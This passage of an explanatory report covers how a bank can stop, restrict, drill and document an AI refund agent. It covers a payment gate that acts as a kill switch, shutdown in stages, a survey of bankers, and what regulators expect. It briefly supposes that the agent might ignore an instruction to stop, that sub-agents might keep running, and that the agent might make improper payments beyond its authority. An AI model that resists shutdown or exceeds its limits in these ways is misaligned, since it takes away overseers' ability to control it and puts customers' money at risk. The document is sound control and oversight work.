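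The gate is a better place to stop the agent than the model or its process, because every payment has to pass the gate and the sub-agents have no credentials of their own. The model might not follow an instruction to stop, and ending one process leaves any other copies and sub-agents running. At the gate, one stored value stops all forty agents at once. The gate checks this value in the same locked step in which it records that it is about to send a payment. It should refuse the agents' other calls too, or they could go on reading customers' files and writing letters. Staff can end the processes afterwards by shutting down the whole isolated environment, so they don't need a complete list of sub-agents.

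If the gate fails, the bank needs a second stop switch that does not depend on it. The payment system can withdraw the gate's credential, or the core banking system can freeze the separate account the agent pays from.

Some payments will be under way when the stop comes, and each needs its own treatment:

| Payment at the moment of the stop | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| The agent has requested it, and the gate has not decided | the gate refuses it |
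| It is waiting for an employee's approval | the gate cancels the request, so a later approval has no effect |
| The gate has reserved the amount but not sent the order | the gate cancels it and releases the reservation |
| The gate has sent the order and has no reply | the gate keeps the reservation and asks the payment system for the outcome |
| The payment has gone out | the gate counts it, and staff try to recover it if it was improper |
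| The agent has scheduled it for a later date | staff cancel it in the payment system |

The running totals show how much money can still leave after a stop. Suppose the agent has paid £36,000 in the last 24 hours, and the gate has reserved another £6,500 but not yet sent £1,500 of it. The gate cancels the £1,500, so at most £5,000 can still go out. If all of it does, the 24-hour total is £41,000, which is within the limit.

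Restarting the agent needs more care than stopping it, so one person should be able to stop it, but two should have to agree before it starts again. The gate must also recover its running total from the log, because restarting from zero would allow the agent another £50,000.

### Who decides, and what replaces the agent

Duffus and May argue that a kill switch is not a real control if managers are unwilling to use it because important work would stop with the agent. The refund agent handles 2,000 requests a day. At five minutes each, employees would need about 167 hours a day to do the same work, or 24 people working seven hours each. Few banks have that many trained people available. A fixed program without a language model could continue to refund duplicate collections through the same gate, provided the gate had not failed. Employees could take urgent cases first, and the bank could tell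 other customers how long they will wait.

The bank can also restrict the agent before stopping it. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), recommends shutting an AI down in steps rather than all at once, because switching it off while it is processing payments can itself disrupt the bank. For the refund agent, the bank could first cut the 24-hour cap to £10,000, then require approval for every payment, then limit the agent to reading records, and finally refuse every action. Engineers should prove these rule sets and have them signed in advance, because people are unlikely to write careful rules during an incident.

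Meghji also notes that most institutions have not defined abnormal behaviour, so nobody would know when to use the switch. The triggers should be definite. For example, a payment that appears in the core banking system but not in the gate's log could stop the agent automatically. Ten times the usual number of refusals in an hour could lower the cap and alert an employee.

For other cases, a named person needs the authority to decide, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Duffus and May warn that when a committee shares responsibility, decisions tend to stall when speed matters most. They add that the vendor often holds the power to switch off its own system. A bank that runs its own gate can at least cut off payments without the vendor's help, although it may still need the vendor to find out what went wrong.

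Only a drill shows how long all this takes. The bank can plant an improper refund to an account of its own and time each stage until the agent can no longer pay. An invented result might look like this:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| A staff review finds the improper refund | 12 hours |
| The alert reaches somebody with authority | 18 minutes |
| She decides to stop the agent | 7 minutes |
| The gate refuses all new payments | 2 seconds |
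| The last payment under way goes out or fails | 4 minutes |

The sequence takes about twelve and a half hours, so the calculated loss stays at £50,000. More frequent reviews would save hours, but making the switch faster would achieve nothing here. Some drills should be run with the usual decision-maker on holiday or the gate not responding, and they should continue until employees or the fixed program are handling cases.

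A few successful drills are weak evidence. After twelve monthly drills without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one fails is about 22%, since 0.78^12 is about 0.05. The bank can test the technical part every night on a copy of the system, but it can't make overnight calls to its managers that often.

### What 230 US bankers said about kill switches

Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, asked US banking professionals which area of AI incidents their institution was least prepared for. Of 230 respondents, 87 (37.83%) chose regulatory reporting of an AI failure and 79 (34.35%) chose kill-switch protocols (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). In total, 72% chose one of these two areas, which is a weaker finding than American Banker's headline that 72% of banks lack kill switches and failure reporting.

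"Least prepared" compares a bank's own capabilities with one another, so the answers do not show how many banks lack a kill switch or failure reporting. A banker whose institution tests its kill switch every month might still choose it if everything else were better, and a banker whose bank has no kill switch might choose failure reporting because that worries her more. Wolters Kluwer's own announcement makes the same mistake as the headline when it describes the 34.35% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

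The survey also counted individual respondents, several of whom may have worked for the same bank. According to Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), the company surveyed them in April 2026, and about 61% were directors, vice-presidents or top executives. Their banks ranged from community banks with under $1 billion in assets to institutions with over $50 billion. The survey is decent evidence that senior people consider incident response a weak point. Finding out how many banks could stop an agent would require a different question, such as when they last tested the switch.

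### What US supervisors ask

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the guidance that US banks had used to judge their models for 15 years, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7 and the OCC called Bulletin 2011-12. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out the new joint guidance, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adopts it for the banks that the OCC supervises. A bank or vendor that still cites SR 11-7 as the current standard for an agent is wrong about both its status and its scope.

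The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Its definition of a model also excludes deterministic rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The first exclusion covers the refund agent's language model, and the second covers its gate. The agencies expect banks to govern such systems through their own risk management. Even where the guidance applies, it is not enforceable, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices.

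Its idea of "effective challenge" is still worth using. It means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. The team that replays the gate's decisions should meet that description.

Examiners have been asking about agents without waiting for new guidance. In June 2026, Reuters reported in The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in routine examinations. Three unnamed sources said examiners asked about kill switches, who has authority to intervene, and how banks oversee their vendors. One said they also asked how a bank would leave a vendor after a safety breach. By October the questions had become more specific, as Reuters reported in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears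 mount, sources say* (2026). They covered:

- what limits a bank places on its systems
- how it monitors and approves their actions
- whether it can track and audit an agent's decisions
- what prevents an agent from exceeding its authority
- how the bank can shut an autonomous system down

The OCC followed on 4 November, announcing its framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The US government now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the framework is about systems in use today. Its 16 components include testing, auditability and independent challenge, and it covers activities such as payments and customer service (OCC, 2026). It creates no new requirements for banks, but Jones Day notes in *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) that examiners may refer to it, and lists limits on permitted use, kill switches and defences against prompt injection among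 its themes.

Two of the ideas in the OCC's framework suit a bank with a gate. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests that a bank may state an agent's boundaries in terms that can be tested, and that examiners may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. A £12,000 refund by the refund agent would still be such a failure even if the bank owed the money. The OCC also ties the strength of controls to the possible consequences, not to technical sophistication. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists payment agents among the uses that may get closer attention. The refund agent moves money largely on its own, so it would probably fall near the top of the framework's four illustrative risk tiers.

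In April the agencies said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC has since asked for comments on its technology examinations, in a request that mentions agentic AI. Further guidance may follow, but neither step creates a rule.

### The UK, the EU and Singapore

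Ian Phoenix of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said at a 2026 conference that the regulator was not writing a new rulebook for agents, according to GFTN's *The Governance of Agentic AI and Frontier Models in Financial Services*. Under the existing Senior Managers Regime, the board and senior managers remain accountable however much autonomy a firm gives an agent. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, the regulator can ask whether she took reasonable steps to prevent it. It would help her to have a proof that the agent stays within its limits, a tested way to stop it, and a record of who approved what.

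The regime doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Freshfields notes that Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA issue guidance on accountability for harm caused by AI and on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. Firms also have to consider whether an agent is a critical part of an important business service and include its failure in their resilience tests.

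Two laws matter most in the EU. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems cover credit scoring and some insurance pricing, so they would apply to a lending agent that scores credit but probably not to the refund agent. These duties include automatic logging and a stop button or similar way for human overseers to interrupt the system. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks since January 2025, whether or not their software uses AI, so it covers both the refund agent and its gate. It requires banks to record, test and approve changes to their systems, report major incidents, and plan how to leave important technology suppliers. Banks must file a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering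 it, so they need their logs in order before an incident.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore published draft guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They cover agents as well as older kinds of AI and call for an inventory of AI uses, an assessment of how much each one matters, and controls from development to retirement. At the conference, Kenneth Gay of the Authority took the same position on accountability as Phoenix.

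None of these texts requires formal proof. The OCC's framework creates no requirements, and the joint US guidance describes validation through testing, analysis of outcomes and monitoring. The AI Act requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. DORA and Singapore's draft also rely on testing and governance. Rule 15c3-5 requires hard controls on orders, but they need only be "reasonably designed".

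A proof is still a good answer when examiners ask what prevents an agent from exceeding its authority. Besides describing its controls and showing that they have worked so far, a bank with a proof can show which assumptions would have to fail before the agent could exceed a limit. The proof doesn't answer examiners' questions about monitoring, vendors or shutdown, and few examiners will want to read Lean, so the bank also needs a short document that links each claim to its evidence.

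### The refund agent's evidence file

The file's first page lists each of the bank's claims, what must be true for it to hold, where the evidence is, and who is responsible for it.

| Claim | Assumptions | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules express the four limits as the bank means them | the vocabulary covers every way of paying | signed sentences, boundary cases, decisions on counterexamples | head of complaints |
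| The gate reads true and current facts | the bank has identified the customer; its records are right | list of who can write each field, £1 test before each decision, audit's recalculations | head of payments data |
| Every payment the agent causes passes the gate | the list of paths is complete | list of interfaces and credentials, comparison with the core banking system | head of security |
| The gate allows only what the rules permit | Lean, the solver and the compiler work correctly | theorems with their axioms, solver results | lead engineer |
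| The running gate is the approved one | the signing keys and the server's chip are secure | two matching builds, attestation records, replay results | head of IT operations |
| The gate sends no payment after a stop | the gate or the second switch responds | proof of formula 5, drill times | duty manager |
| The agent can lose at most £150,000 in 72 hours | the claims above hold | calculation from the 24-hour cap, review schedule | chief risk officer |
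| The model makes improper requests in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary cases (95% confidence) | test cases are independent and resemble real ones | 3,000 new cases without a failure, with the model's version | head of model testing |

The page should label the last claim as a measurement so that readers do not mistake it for a proof. This claim lapses with every new model, while the claims about the gate do not. Each row should therefore give the date of its evidence and the changes that would void it. If a claim has lapsed, the owner should mark it as open, and the bank should restrict or stop the agent if a limit depends on that claim.

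An examiner can test the file by choosing one old payment, such as the £1,500 refund for the duplicate mortgage collection. The bank should be able to produce the payment's log entry, show which rules were in force and who signed them, confirm from the attestation record which gate was running, and replay the decision while she waits. She can then choose a refund from the core banking system rather than from the log and ask to see the gate's entry for it. If the gate has no entry, the claim that every payment passes through it is false.
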